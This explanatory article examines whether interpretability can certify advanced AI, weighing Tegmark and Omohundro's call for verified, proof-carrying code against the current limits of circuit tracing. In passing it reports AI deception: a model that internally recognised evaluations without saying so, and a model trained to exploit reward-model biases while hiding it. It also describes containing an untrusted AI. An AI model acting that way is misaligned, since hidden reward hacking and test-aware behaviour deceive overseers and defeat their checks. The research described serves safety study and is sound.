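# Can interpretability certify advanced AI? The provable-safety critique and the proposal to extract verifiable code

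## What does it mean to certify an AI model?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs by working out what its internal parts do. In formal verification, an older branch of computer science, engineers prove mathematically that a system meets a precise requirement on every input it may receive. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research, proposed combining the two so that advanced AI would come with a certificate. In this debate, certifying a model means giving an argument, which outsiders can check, that the model has a named property under stated assumptions. Engineers have long known roughly what such an argument looks like for a bridge or a braking system, but a neural network is harder to certify because of how developers make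 it.

### Weights instead of rules

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a stored number (a weight), adds up the results and passes on the total. In the simplest designs, it passes on zero if the total is negative. A neuron there with inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −1 gets 1 − 3 = −2, so it passes on 0. The number a neuron passes on is called its activation. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have billions of weights, and nobody chooses them by hand. The developer starts with random weights, has the network guess each next word in a huge body of text, and after each batch of guesses adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

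Programmers wrote the rule for each deduction in tax software, so an auditor who wonders why the software refused one can find the line responsible. There is no such line to explain why a language model correctly names Austin as the capital of Texas. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, wrote in *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) that researchers know the mathematics of the trained network exactly but don't know why those operations produce the behaviour they see. Anthropic added that this makes it hard to diagnose failures and to certify that a model is safe.

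### Looking inside

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes layers of neurons, which process the information at each token, and attention layers, which move information from one token to another. Each attention layer contains several attention heads. For each token, a head computes how strongly to draw on each earlier token, then copies in information from those that score high.

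The best-known kind of attention head is the induction head. Suppose a text mentions "Ana Petrova" and, a page later, "Ana" again. At the second "Ana", an induction head draws on the token that followed the first one, which makes "Petrova" a likely next word. Other heads are less specialized. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examines one in Claude Haiku 3.5 that does three unrelated jobs: it joins the two pieces into which the model splits a year such as 1776, joins the pieces of long words, and helps measure the width of a line of text.

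Single neurons gave researchers the same trouble earlier. In one small language model Anthropic found a neuron that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Many researchers therefore stopped treating the neuron as the natural unit and looked for features. A feature is a pattern of activation across many neurons that stands, ideally, for one recognisable thing. The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It turns a list of activations into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild the original from it. In the standard version, training minimises

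‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ|fᵢ|

where x is the original list, x̂ the rebuilt one, f the long list in between, and λ a number that sets how heavily to penalise non-zero entries. Each entry of f is a candidate feature, and a person or another model labels it by reading the passages that activate it. With this method Anthropic split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, among them one for DNA sequences and one for legal language.

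Recent papers cast doubt on whether researchers needed to turn from neurons to autoencoder features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that a model's computation can be described about as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what each neuron adds to the output, rather than what makes it fire, and found that it contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) makes the strongest claim, a preliminary estimate that roughly 90% of neurons in one open model have a single main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. So researchers have yet to agree on which parts of a model an explanation should mention.

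An explanation also has to connect the parts. A circuit is a group of parts and connections that together produce some piece of behaviour. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines it as a causal subgraph of the model's internal computation. Two features may activate together without either affecting the answer, so researchers test for causation by replacing an internal activation with one from a different situation and measuring how the output changes. Most methods for discovering circuits rely on this procedure, according to *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026).

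Lindsey and colleagues did this with a sentence that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "Austin". Their diagram of the computation suggested two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, features for "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". That is good evidence that an internal Texas step helps to produce the answer to this prompt. (It is not the whole story even there, since the researchers also found a shortcut that runs alongside the two steps.)

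Extending an explanation from one prompt to every prompt is much harder, and the head that joins the pieces of years shows how the explanation can fail. All the examples that Luger and colleagues had examined fitted the rule "this head links the two pieces of any year from 1000 to 1999". When they then tried one year after another in a fixed sentence, the head responded strongly only up to 1986, a cut-off that the earlier evidence had not revealed. Testing a thousand years in one sentence is quick, but nobody can test every possible sentence.

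### Proving a program correct

Formal verification is a way to make claims about all inputs without trying them. It needs a program, a specification and a proof checker. Take a function that returns the larger of two whole numbers. The specification, meaning a precise mathematical statement of what a system must or must not do, has two clauses in this case: the result is at least as large as each input, and the result equals one of them. Without the second clause, a function that ignored minus signs and returned the sum of the two numbers would pass. In Dafny, a language for writing programs together with their specifications, the whole thing looks like this:

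```
method Max(a: int, b: int) returns (m: int)
  ensures m >= a && m >= b
  ensures m == a || m == b
{
  if a > b { m := a; } else { m := b; }
}
```

The two lines beginning with "ensures" are the specification, and the part in braces is the program.

A tester would run the function on some pairs, say 3 and 5, then 5 and 3, then two negative numbers. On a computer that stores whole numbers in 32 bits, there are 2⁶⁴ pairs, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 585 years. Testing only a sample can miss a fault. Suppose the function instead subtracts b from a, then returns a if the difference is positive and b otherwise. This gives the right answer for any two numbers between minus one billion and one billion. But 2,000,000,000 minus −2,000,000,000 is 4,000,000,000, which does not fit in 32 bits. On typical hardware the difference wraps round to a negative number, and the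 function returns −2,000,000,000 as the larger number.

A proof considers two cases. If a is greater than b, the program in the box returns a. Otherwise, it returns b. In both cases, the result is one of the inputs and is at least as large as both. Every pair of inputs falls under one of these cases, so the proof covers them all.

For something this small, a reader can check the reasoning by eye. Real software needs a proof checker, a small program that confirms each step of a formal proof. Tegmark and Omohundro emphasize that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, yet the checker for one system, Metamath, is about 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. It also makes no difference who wrote the proof. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic uses Claude to formalize proof of Fermat's Last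 Theorem* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Claude produced a computer-checkable version of Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof, which had originally taken months to verify. Anyone relying on the new version has to trust the checker and make sure that the theorem is stated correctly, but doesn't have to trust Claude. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal likewise allows an AI to write the code and the proof, but not the checker.

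The method has worked on serious software. Tegmark and Omohundro cite seL4, the core of an operating system, for which people wrote both the code and the proofs "with gargantuan effort". Such effort is the usual obstacle. Yao (2026) writes in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* that verified code is still so expensive that companies rarely use it in production.

### Tests, safety cases and proofs

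People use the word "assurance" for at least three things, and much of the disagreement about certifying AI comes from sliding between them.

The most familiar kind of evidence comes from tests. A failed test proves that a fault exists, but passed tests support only a statistical claim. If a model gets through 10,000 randomly drawn prompts without a failure, one can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 prompts drawn in the same way. A service that handles a billion prompts a day could still fail about 300,000 times a day within that limit. The limit also doesn't apply to attackers, who do not choose prompts at random. In addition, a model may behave differently in a test than in use. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports cases, found before the release of Claude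 Opus 4.6, in which the model's internal activations indicated that it was being evaluated while its written output did not mention it. Tegmark and Omohundro call passing such evaluations "necessary but not sufficient" for safety, and few researchers on any side would disagree.

A safety case is broader and can use both test results and formal proofs as evidence. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define it as a documented, structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context of operation. The argument breaks a top-level claim into smaller ones and explains why the evidence supports each. A developer might claim that a model cannot carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, argue that any system able to do so could also do a set of easier tasks, and present the model's failures on those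 tasks as evidence. The conclusion is only as strong as the weakest step in the argument, and people have to judge each step. In aviation and nuclear power, they have had precise designs and known hazards to help them. Lee and colleagues point out that AI developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training, and that an outside supplier may update the model used in a finished product, so that the argument no longer describes the system in use.

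A proof gives the strongest guarantee but also the narrowest, since it shows only that a mathematical object satisfies a mathematical statement. The function that subtracts b from a is correct over the whole numbers of ordinary mathematics, which have no upper limit, and a proof checker would rightly accept a proof of that. The function still returns the wrong answer on the 32-bit machine, because the proof is about numbers that the machine does not have. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) makes explicit what a verification result depends on. A verifier takes in a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to verify, and returns yes or no, typically with a counterexample when the answer is no. A yes holds in the real world only as far as both models match it and the property captures what people care about. These conditions are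 easy to meet for sorting numbers, but Seshia and colleagues ask what the specification would be for a module that has to tell pedestrians from other objects.

Authorising a model is a separate decision from certifying it, however strong the certificate. Whoever has the power to allow or forbid deployment has to decide questions that no proof settles, such as how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it. A regulator can authorise a product on test evidence alone, as drug regulators do after clinical trials, or refuse one whose certificate covers the wrong property. In the process that Lee and colleagues describe, the developer builds the safety case and a government body or accredited third party examines it before approval. Tegmark and Omohundro would tie authorisation much more closely to certification. They compare their scheme to the US Food and Drug Administration, with society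 agreeing on the safety standards, but they want automatic enforcement, so that powerful hardware would run only code that carries a proof of compliance.

### Three aims for interpretability

Tegmark and Omohundro list three aims for interpretability in that scheme: to diagnose whether a system is trustworthy, to improve its trustworthiness, and to guarantee it.

Much current work serves the first two. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for example, were diagnosing when they looked for signs that a model had recognised a test. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to understand networks completely. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has shifted towards monitoring models for misbehaviour that their written reasoning does not reveal, and towards tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour after the fact. Google DeepMind's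 team made a similar turn a year earlier, away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards what Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) call "pragmatic interpretability" in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Partial explanations can be very useful for this kind of work, because finding the cause of one bad action is informative even if most of the network remains unexplained.

A guarantee must also cover the unexplained part of a model. Tegmark and Omohundro say that interpretability will provide a guarantee if its tools can convert the knowledge and algorithms inside a trained network into verified code. They expect the network to be too messy to verify, so they would deploy the code in its place. Hardly anyone disputes that interpretability can help with diagnosis and improvement. The disagreement is about whether explanations of a network could ever supply a guarantee, and whether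 converting the network into code would do any better.

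## Why do provable-safety advocates say interpretability cannot certify a superhuman model?

Tegmark and Omohundro are among interpretability's keenest supporters, but they deny that an explanation of a network can certify it. They value understanding a network mainly as a way to extract its knowledge into a program that someone can verify. Omohundro spoke on provably safe AI at an interpretability conference at MIT in May 2023. A few months later, he and Tegmark wrote that the field had made more fundamental progress in a year than all of traditional neuroscience combined. Tegmark's group then built a tool that automatically turns small networks into Python programs. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) calls this work "a modest first step". Tegmark also contributed to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025).

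### The argument

Tegmark and Omohundro make their case in several different parts of the paper. In order, it runs roughly like this:

1. A very powerful AI may act against people, on its own account or in the hands of a malicious person, and may well find any way that exists to violate a safety property.
2. If a safety property has no proof, then a way to violate it exists.
3. What people learn by studying a network is evidence about it, and an adversary smarter than they are can manipulate evidence.
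4. No adversary, however smart, can get a false theorem past a correct proof checker.
5. Neural networks are too messy to verify directly.

Therefore, interpretability can guarantee safety only if it ends in code with a checked proof.

Provable-safety advocates write that extraction would deliver the guarantee, which does not by itself rule out other ways of getting it. The claim that only extraction would deliver it is a reconstruction, based on their further statement that "the only absolutely trustable information comes from mathematical proof", which does rule out the other ways.

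This argument depends mostly on treating the model as a possible adversary. An engineer who designs a bridge can ignore a failure that would take a one-in-a-billion combination of wind and traffic, because nobody is trying to produce that combination. An adversary would search for such rare failures, and interpretability can miss them. For instance, the first explanation of the attention head that joins the pieces of years missed the cut-off at 1986. That gap was harmless, but if a tool for detecting deception had a similar one, a model that discovered it could deceive people without setting off the tool.

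Tegmark's favourite example shows how evidence differs from proof. In *Provably Safe AI*, a short talk, Tegmark (2023) described a network that had learned to add binary numbers. Michaud and colleagues examined about 10,000 internal states of a network for this task and found that they formed four tight clusters, which they read as the four combinations of two bits, the digit to write down and the digit to carry. This suggests a convincing explanation, that the network adds the way schoolchildren do, but the explanation rests on those 10,000 observations, and the network could still make a mistake on an input nobody tried. Tegmark's group used software to produce Python code from the network, then proved in Dafny that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. The proof didn't cover the network itself, but it didn't need to, because the code could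 replace the network.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect powerful AIs to take over much of interpretability, so one AI that people cannot fully trust would be explaining another. Using such an AI to write proofs is harmless because the proof checker catches any error, but nobody has a comparable program to confirm that an explanation of a large network leaves nothing out.

Tegmark and Omohundro support their premise about evidence least. They write that it is "very easy" to manipulate beliefs and evidence in an adversarial setting. That is plausible for what a model writes about itself, but less obvious for interpretability, where researchers can read every activation, change it and observe the effect. They stress this advantage over ordinary neuroscience themselves, and they give no example of a network that fooled such an experiment. Still, their conclusion needs only the weaker claim that this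 kind of evidence falls short of a guarantee, which many others accept. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper whose 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, calls interpretability a useful tool that does not provide the strong assurances formal verification can.

### Proof-carrying code

Proof-carrying code is software that comes with a formal proof that it meets a specification. The recipient checks the proof before running the code. George Necula and Peter Lee introduced the idea in 1996 for use in operating systems. An application that needs only some of the data packets arriving over a network can give the kernel, the core of the operating system, a small filter program that selects them. The filter runs inside the kernel, where a faulty or malicious one could overwrite almost anything. The supplier therefore attaches a proof that the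 filter accesses only the memory it is allowed to. The kernel checks the proof once, then runs the filter at full speed, regardless of who supplied it. If someone alters the code in transit, either the proof no longer fits and the kernel rejects the code, or the altered code still meets the specification.

Early applications concerned low-level properties of this sort. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the method to advanced AI, and their path has three steps:

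1. AI discovers algorithms and knowledge, as it does now through training.
2. AI rewrites these as proof-carrying code.
3. Industry adopts a worldwide standard for hardware and operating systems that run only code with a valid proof of compliance, with specifications that match the risk.

People would still write the specifications, with help from AI. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro thought the hardest parts were generating the code and the proof, and they saw two ways to get the code. First, a language model could express what it has learned as code, much as a physicist who can predict how a ball falls can also write the equation. They worried that this method might require artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and that by then it could be too late. Second, another AI with full access to the model's weights could work out the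 algorithm the model uses. They call this artificial neuroscience, and it is the role they propose for interpretability.

Tegmark has since put more weight on the first way. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, a later talk under the same title, conjectured that networks can export a larger share of their knowledge as they become more intelligent. He observed that cats can't code, while people can write down a modest fraction of what they know. By September 2026, Tegmark (2026), in *Neural network interpretability*, was calling such self-export into verified code "the ultimate interpretability challenge". If the conjecture is right, extraction gets easier as models improve, but the earlier worry about timing remains, because the models that export best would also be the most dangerous to run before extraction.

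However the code is produced, the deployed system would generally not be a neural network, a claim Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge is controversial. They argue that networks are messy and that their power comes from how they learn. Small changes to a network's weights change its error smoothly, so training can improve it gradually, whereas a search through all possible Python programs has no such smooth changes to guide it. After training, they say, a network is just one of several parallel computing architectures, and verified software could replace it without loss of performance.

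Others who like verified software have doubts about this part. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds supported using AI to write verified software but thought developers who did this instead of building generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. David Dalrymple, lead author on the 2024 position paper, now describes a softer version. In July 2026, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he spoke of deploying software that may contain small neural networks, each for a single task, so that people can check what it does. He has also given up on the worldwide coordination that his plan assumed, and the hardware standard in Tegmark and Omohundro's third step would need a good deal of it.

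### From "no proof" to "an exploit exists"

The premise that a property without a proof must be open to violation comes from Gödel's completeness theorem, which is a different result from his better-known incompleteness theorems. In logic, a model of some axioms is any structure in which all of them hold. (The word has nothing to do with AI models here.) The theorem covers first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all x" and "there is an x", and can be put this way:

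If a statement φ is true in every model of the axioms T, then there is a proof of φ from T.

So if T does not prove φ, some model of T makes φ false. Tegmark and Omohundro take T to describe a computer and its program, and φ to be a safety property. They note that even the largest computers have only finitely many states, and conclude that if the property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it.

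But the theorem guarantees only that some structure fits the axioms, and that structure may not be the actual machine. Suppose the axioms include the rule that a counter goes up by one at every step but omit that it starts at zero. Nobody can then prove that the counter never shows a negative number, because a counter that starts at −5 also fits the axioms. The real counter starts at zero, so it is safe, and no attacker can exploit the gap in the axioms that prevents the proof.

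For a finite machine, one can close that gap by listing every state and the states that can follow it. The inference then works, but it no longer needs Gödel. The search starts from all permitted starting states, adds every state the machine can reach from them in one step on any input, and repeats until nothing new appears, which must happen eventually because the number of states is finite. If the search has found a forbidden state, the path to it is an exploit; otherwise, the record of the search proves that the machine cannot reach one. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) is otherwise very pessimistic about certification, but agrees in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that this method can determine whether one fixed finite system can reach a forbidden state, though in the worst case the computation is intractable.

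"Intractable" understates the difficulty of checking every possible state of a computer's memory, because a memory of n bits has 2ⁿ states. A memory of 300 bits, enough for about 37 characters of plain text, has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For one gigabyte, the number of states has about 2.4 billion digits. A proof that checked them one by one exists, but it would be useless.

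Most real proofs avoid the enumeration, as the two-case proof about the larger of two numbers does, but such a shortcut isn't guaranteed. Consider the statement that n + 1 pigeons don't fit into n holes, one to a hole. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that in resolution, a method many automated solvers rely on, even the shortest proof of this statement grows exponentially with n. Other proof systems can prove it briefly. So a property can be obviously true even though, when n is large, any proof a particular prover could find would be too long to be practical.

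A failed search for a proof is therefore weak evidence of an exploit. The prover may have missed a short proof, or only long proofs may exist. A Bayesian Investor blog review of the 2023 paper adds that the specification may be stricter than safety requires, in which case a missing proof is not evidence of danger. The reviewer also suspects that Tegmark and Omohundro are counting on a nearly exhaustive search for proofs.

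The inference also has a problem in the other direction, because a way to violate a property can exist but be practically impossible to find. For example, if a lock opens with a 256-bit key, the statement "no thief can open it" is strictly false, since a thief might guess the key. But at a billion billion guesses a second, trying every key would take more than 10⁴¹ times the age of the universe. Tegmark and Omohundro allow for such cases elsewhere, when they call for proofs that undesirable outcomes have probabilities below a stated limit. If such proofs are acceptable, a system isn't necessarily unsafe just because no one can prove that a violation is impossible.

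Tegmark and Omohundro's practical advice still holds. They recommend creating code and proof together, in small pieces. An engineer who has to verify an arbitrary program can only hope for a short proof, but one who can choose the program can write it so that the proof stays short. A proof that is a string of 40 binary symbols has about a trillion candidates. If it splits into two independent halves of 20 symbols each, there are about two million in total. This is a good reason to extract code instead of verifying whatever training produced, and it doesn't depend on the completeness theorem.

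### Does the alternative meet the same standard?

Even if the plan works and a chip refuses every program without a valid proof, the proof still relies on a description of the chip. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have hacked formally verified systems through the hardware's physical properties, and cite research on Rowhammer. In that attack, a program accesses one row of memory cells so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. A proof that assumes memory keeps what a program stores in it doesn't cover this attack.

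Tegmark and Omohundro propose verifying the hardware as well, and they acknowledge that much is missing. Nobody yet has a general way to bound the error from treating a physical device as a computation, or to prove that a device will detect every kind of tampering. In one attack they mention, a rare instruction charges a capacitor hidden in a chip until it opens a back door. For sensors, they suggest comparing several, aiming for "extremely high confidence" about the state of a physical system. The Bayesian Investor review finds the paper's messages about certainty mildly conflicting, which seems fair. Agreement between sensors is evidence, not proof, and an adversary might fake it. If such evidence is good enough for the hardware, Tegmark and Omohundro need to explain why evidence from inside a network is not.

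If a developer certifies a network based on an explanation of how it works, any mistake in the explanation is also a mistake in the certificate. The developer could instead turn the explanation into code and prove the code safe. A mistake in the explanation could then make the program useless or make the proof fail, but it wouldn't be dangerous, because any program that passes the check meets its specification, even if it imitates the network badly. The proof checker also stays a few hundred lines long however capable the AI becomes, while an explanation of the AI would presumably have to grow with it.

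Dalrymple and colleagues defend the wider approach more modestly. They write that any strategy for safe AI rests on beliefs about the real world that could be wrong. Their approach puts these beliefs into a world model, a mathematical description of how a system's actions affect its surroundings, where others can examine them. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's version of this worry, that a safety proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physics changes. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that today's theories are reliable within known limits, and that a specification can require the system to stay within them. This position is reasonable, but it gives up the sharp contrast between proof and belief that the 2023 paper used to dismiss everything short of proof.

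Tegmark himself has occasionally asked for less than an absolute guarantee. In the 2023 talk he wanted harm to be impossible "according to the laws of physics", but his policy proposal was to ban AGI that lacks "quantitative safety bounds at least". Interpretability might help establish such a bound. Dalrymple and colleagues consider two components that each fail at most once in 1,000 cases. If the failures are independent, both components fail together at most once in a million cases. They suggest that knowledge of a network's internals might support similar reasoning about a single model. The independence assumption is the weak point because an adversary would search for inputs that defeat both components at once.

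The demand for proof is least consistent when applied to training. Tegmark and Omohundro want powerful hardware to run only proven code, but training a network requires running it many times before anyone has extracted or proved anything. The Bayesian Investor review points out that the rule would forbid training new networks on such hardware unless someone could prove the training run safe, perhaps by showing that no information leaves it except through the proof-checking process. Dalrymple's 2026 version accepts that the AI itself is unsafe and treats it "kind of like uranium." Developers keep it in an engineered container, have it produce software with proofs, and take out only what passes the check. Such a container may be much easier to verify than a network because it doesn't have to be intelligent. But it has to hold a system that may be smarter than the container's builders, and it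 has to work before any proven code exists to replace that system.

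## How much of a large model can researchers explain today?

Tegmark and Omohundro's argument assumes that explanations of neural networks are partial and that nobody can fully check them. An explanation may leave out most of the computation, describe steps that the model does not take, or fit the evidence only as well as a rival explanation does. It may also fail to show that a dangerous mechanism is absent, because researchers who search for one and find nothing may have missed it.

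An engineer who wants to know why a model gave one strange answer can tolerate many of these limitations. They are a bigger problem for certification, because most safety properties require that something never happens.

### Coverage

The experiment with Dallas and Austin was part of an effort at Anthropic to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from a prompt to the next word. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to predict a layer of neurons' output from its input, so that it can take the layer's place. "Cross-layer" means that a feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. Replacing the neurons with the transcoder gives a replacement model, built from features that people can try to label.

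The replacement is far from perfect. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active on a typical token, and its reconstruction of the neurons' output had a normalised error of 21.7%. On a smaller 18-layer model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test excluded easy prompts, using only those that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.

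For any one prompt, the researchers therefore add terms that correct the transcoder's errors and copy the attention patterns from the original model, so that the corrected version reproduces the original's output exactly. They then draw a graph with features as points and influences as arrows, and delete the points that matter least. With their usual settings, this removes about nine in ten points, and the share of behaviour the graph explains falls by about 20%.

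Lindsey and colleagues estimate that these graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This does not mean they can explain a quarter of the model. They chose their published examples from the successes, and they write that even those capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The correction terms have no interpretation.

The graphs also leave out why attention heads move the information they do. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". The graph traces the three letters back to "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but shows almost no influence from "National". The researchers suspect that "National" matters mainly by changing the attention patterns, which their method treats as fixed.

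Google DeepMind's interpretability team found a different sign of missing coverage in early 2025. The team trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. On kinds of prompt absent from the training data, probes using the raw activations did better than probes using a sparse autoencoder's features. The autoencoder had evidently lost usable information about harmful intent that was present in the model. The result covers only one tool and one task, but the task is close to what a safety team would want the tool for. The team put less effort into autoencoders afterwards, and that December Nanda, Smith and colleagues described its wider turn to pragmatic work.

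Researchers have no agreed way to measure how much of a model they understand. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. This is compatible with the figure of a quarter, which is a share of prompts, because one can learn something satisfying about a prompt while understanding almost nothing else in the model. Several groups have since reimplemented the tracing method, so outsiders can try it, although the open models that Neuronpedia lists for one of the main tools have only about one to four billion parameters.

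### Faithfulness

Because of the correction terms, a graph's agreement with the model on a given prompt is no evidence that the two work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues test whether they do by making the same change inside the original model and the corrected replacement, then comparing the effects on later layers. One layer later, the effects point in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would be identical), with a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies then compound from layer to layer. The replacement can get the size of the effects badly wrong. Larger transcoders make this error worse even though they reconstruct the neurons' output better, so improving coverage can reduce faithfulness.

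Individual claims are more reliable than the replacement as a whole. When the researchers switched off one feature in the original model and measured the effect on another, the graph's influence scores ranked the effects fairly well, with a correlation of 0.72. They also test the important steps of a graph one at a time, as when they swapped Texas for California. But the way these experiments hold earlier layers fixed guarantees some of the predicted effects, so Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on changes in the model's final output.

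A simpler explanation of a model can be less faithful to it. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" and traced the computation with two kinds of transcoder. With a separate transcoder for each layer, features for Copenhagen activate a feature for Denmark, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other through later layers. The cross-layer transcoder collapses these repeated steps into a much shorter path, which is easier to read. If the original model does contain the reinforcing loop, the shorter graph is wrong about it. In small logical networks whose true circuit is known in advance, a cross-layer transcoder can likewise turn a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps that gives the same answers. The training penalty that keeps features sparse encourages this.

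A developer looking for the cause of a fault could accept some of this error, since a wrong lead only wastes time. Certification would require showing that the error stays small on inputs nobody has traced, but each of these graphs describes only one prompt.

### Uniqueness

The small network that learned binary addition can be explained equally well in two ways. Tegmark's group interpreted its four clusters of internal states as combinations of a digit to write and a digit to carry. In each column, the network adds two bits and the carry from the previous column, so the total is 0, 1, 2 or 3. The four clusters could also stand for these four totals. A total of 2 means "write 0, carry 1", and the other totals match up in the same way, so both explanations predict the same sums.

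This ambiguity is harmless because the network adds correctly under either explanation. Ambiguity is dangerous when two explanations agree on every input researchers have tried but disagree on others. For example, "any year from 1000 to 1999" and "years up to 1986" both fitted the early examples of how one attention head joins the pieces of years.

Explanations of large models are less tidy. Subhash Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that language models add numbers partly by tracking remainders, as if turning the hands of several clocks, such as one that goes round every 10 and another every 100. Ameisen and colleagues traced addition in Haiku and found some features that work more like a lookup table (a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 gives one ending in 5) and others that estimate the size of the answer. They consider the two accounts mostly compatible, but some of their features,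 such as one for numbers that start with 95, don't fit the clock account. They also caution that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, say that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation. They cite a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that neither of the two main approaches leads to a unique answer. Researchers who start from a candidate algorithm and look for it in the network can find several circuits that match it, while those who isolate a circuit and then ask what it computes can find several algorithms that fit.

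Sun and Toneva work on the easier problem of determining whether two models use the same algorithm, without identifying the algorithm. They alter parts of each model that play no role in the task, producing variants that should still work the same way. Then they test whether variants of one model resemble each other internally more than they resemble the other model. The score is 1 if the comparison can't distinguish the two models and 0 if it always can.

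Researchers first tried this on a task where they knew the right answer. The model must say whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task in RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. Four of the algorithms sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. The researchers turned each algorithm into 100 transformers. All 600 were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy alone would not have separated the sorting models from the counting ones. Different sorting algorithms had an average similarity score of 0.43, while sorting and counting algorithms scored only 0.01 against each other.

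Researchers compared real language models from two families, GPT-2 and Pythia, using sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". The largest model had about 2.9 billion parameters. Models from the same family scored 0.73 on average in one family and 0.92 in the other, but models from different families scored only 0.13. This agrees with what earlier researchers had found by hand.

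This is an advance in comparing explanations, and it might let researchers study a small model in place of a large one, but it doesn't supply the missing standard for a correct explanation. Sun and Toneva chose which parts of GPT-2 and Pythia to alter using circuits that others had already identified, so an error in those circuits could carry over into their results. Two models can also use the same algorithm for one kind of sentence while differing in everything else they do.

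### Absence

Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyming word before writing the line that ends with it. They found features for the planned word in about half the poems they examined. For the other half, they could not tell whether the model had not planned ahead or the transcoder lacked a feature for the word.

They met the same problem when they asked Haiku for the cosine of a large number. The model gave an answer, but the graph contained no sign of a real calculation. The researchers write that they can't rule out a computation that their method doesn't detect, so the graph doesn't prove that the model made the answer up. For the same reason, finding no sign that a model was planning an attack wouldn't prove that it wasn't planning one.

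Interpretability has worked better when the mechanism exists and researchers know roughly what to look for. In one case, researchers had trained a model to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, and not to reveal that it was doing so. One of these biases favoured poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for the biases that was active in all 100 short chats they tried, but in only 1 of 100 cases when they removed the chat format from the same text. When they suppressed this and related features, the probability that the model would start such a verse in their example fell from about 48% to 12%.

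That is good evidence of a hidden goal, but the researchers had the advantage of knowing what the goal was. The same model also shows why finding one mechanism doesn't rule out others. When asked for the best ingredient for a soup, it answered "Chocolate". Researchers had trained it directly to favour chocolate in recipes, but had not directly trained the behaviour seen in the verses. Features for the hidden goal contributed to the soup answer, but stronger routes ran from ordinary cooking features to the answer and bypassed the hidden-goal features.

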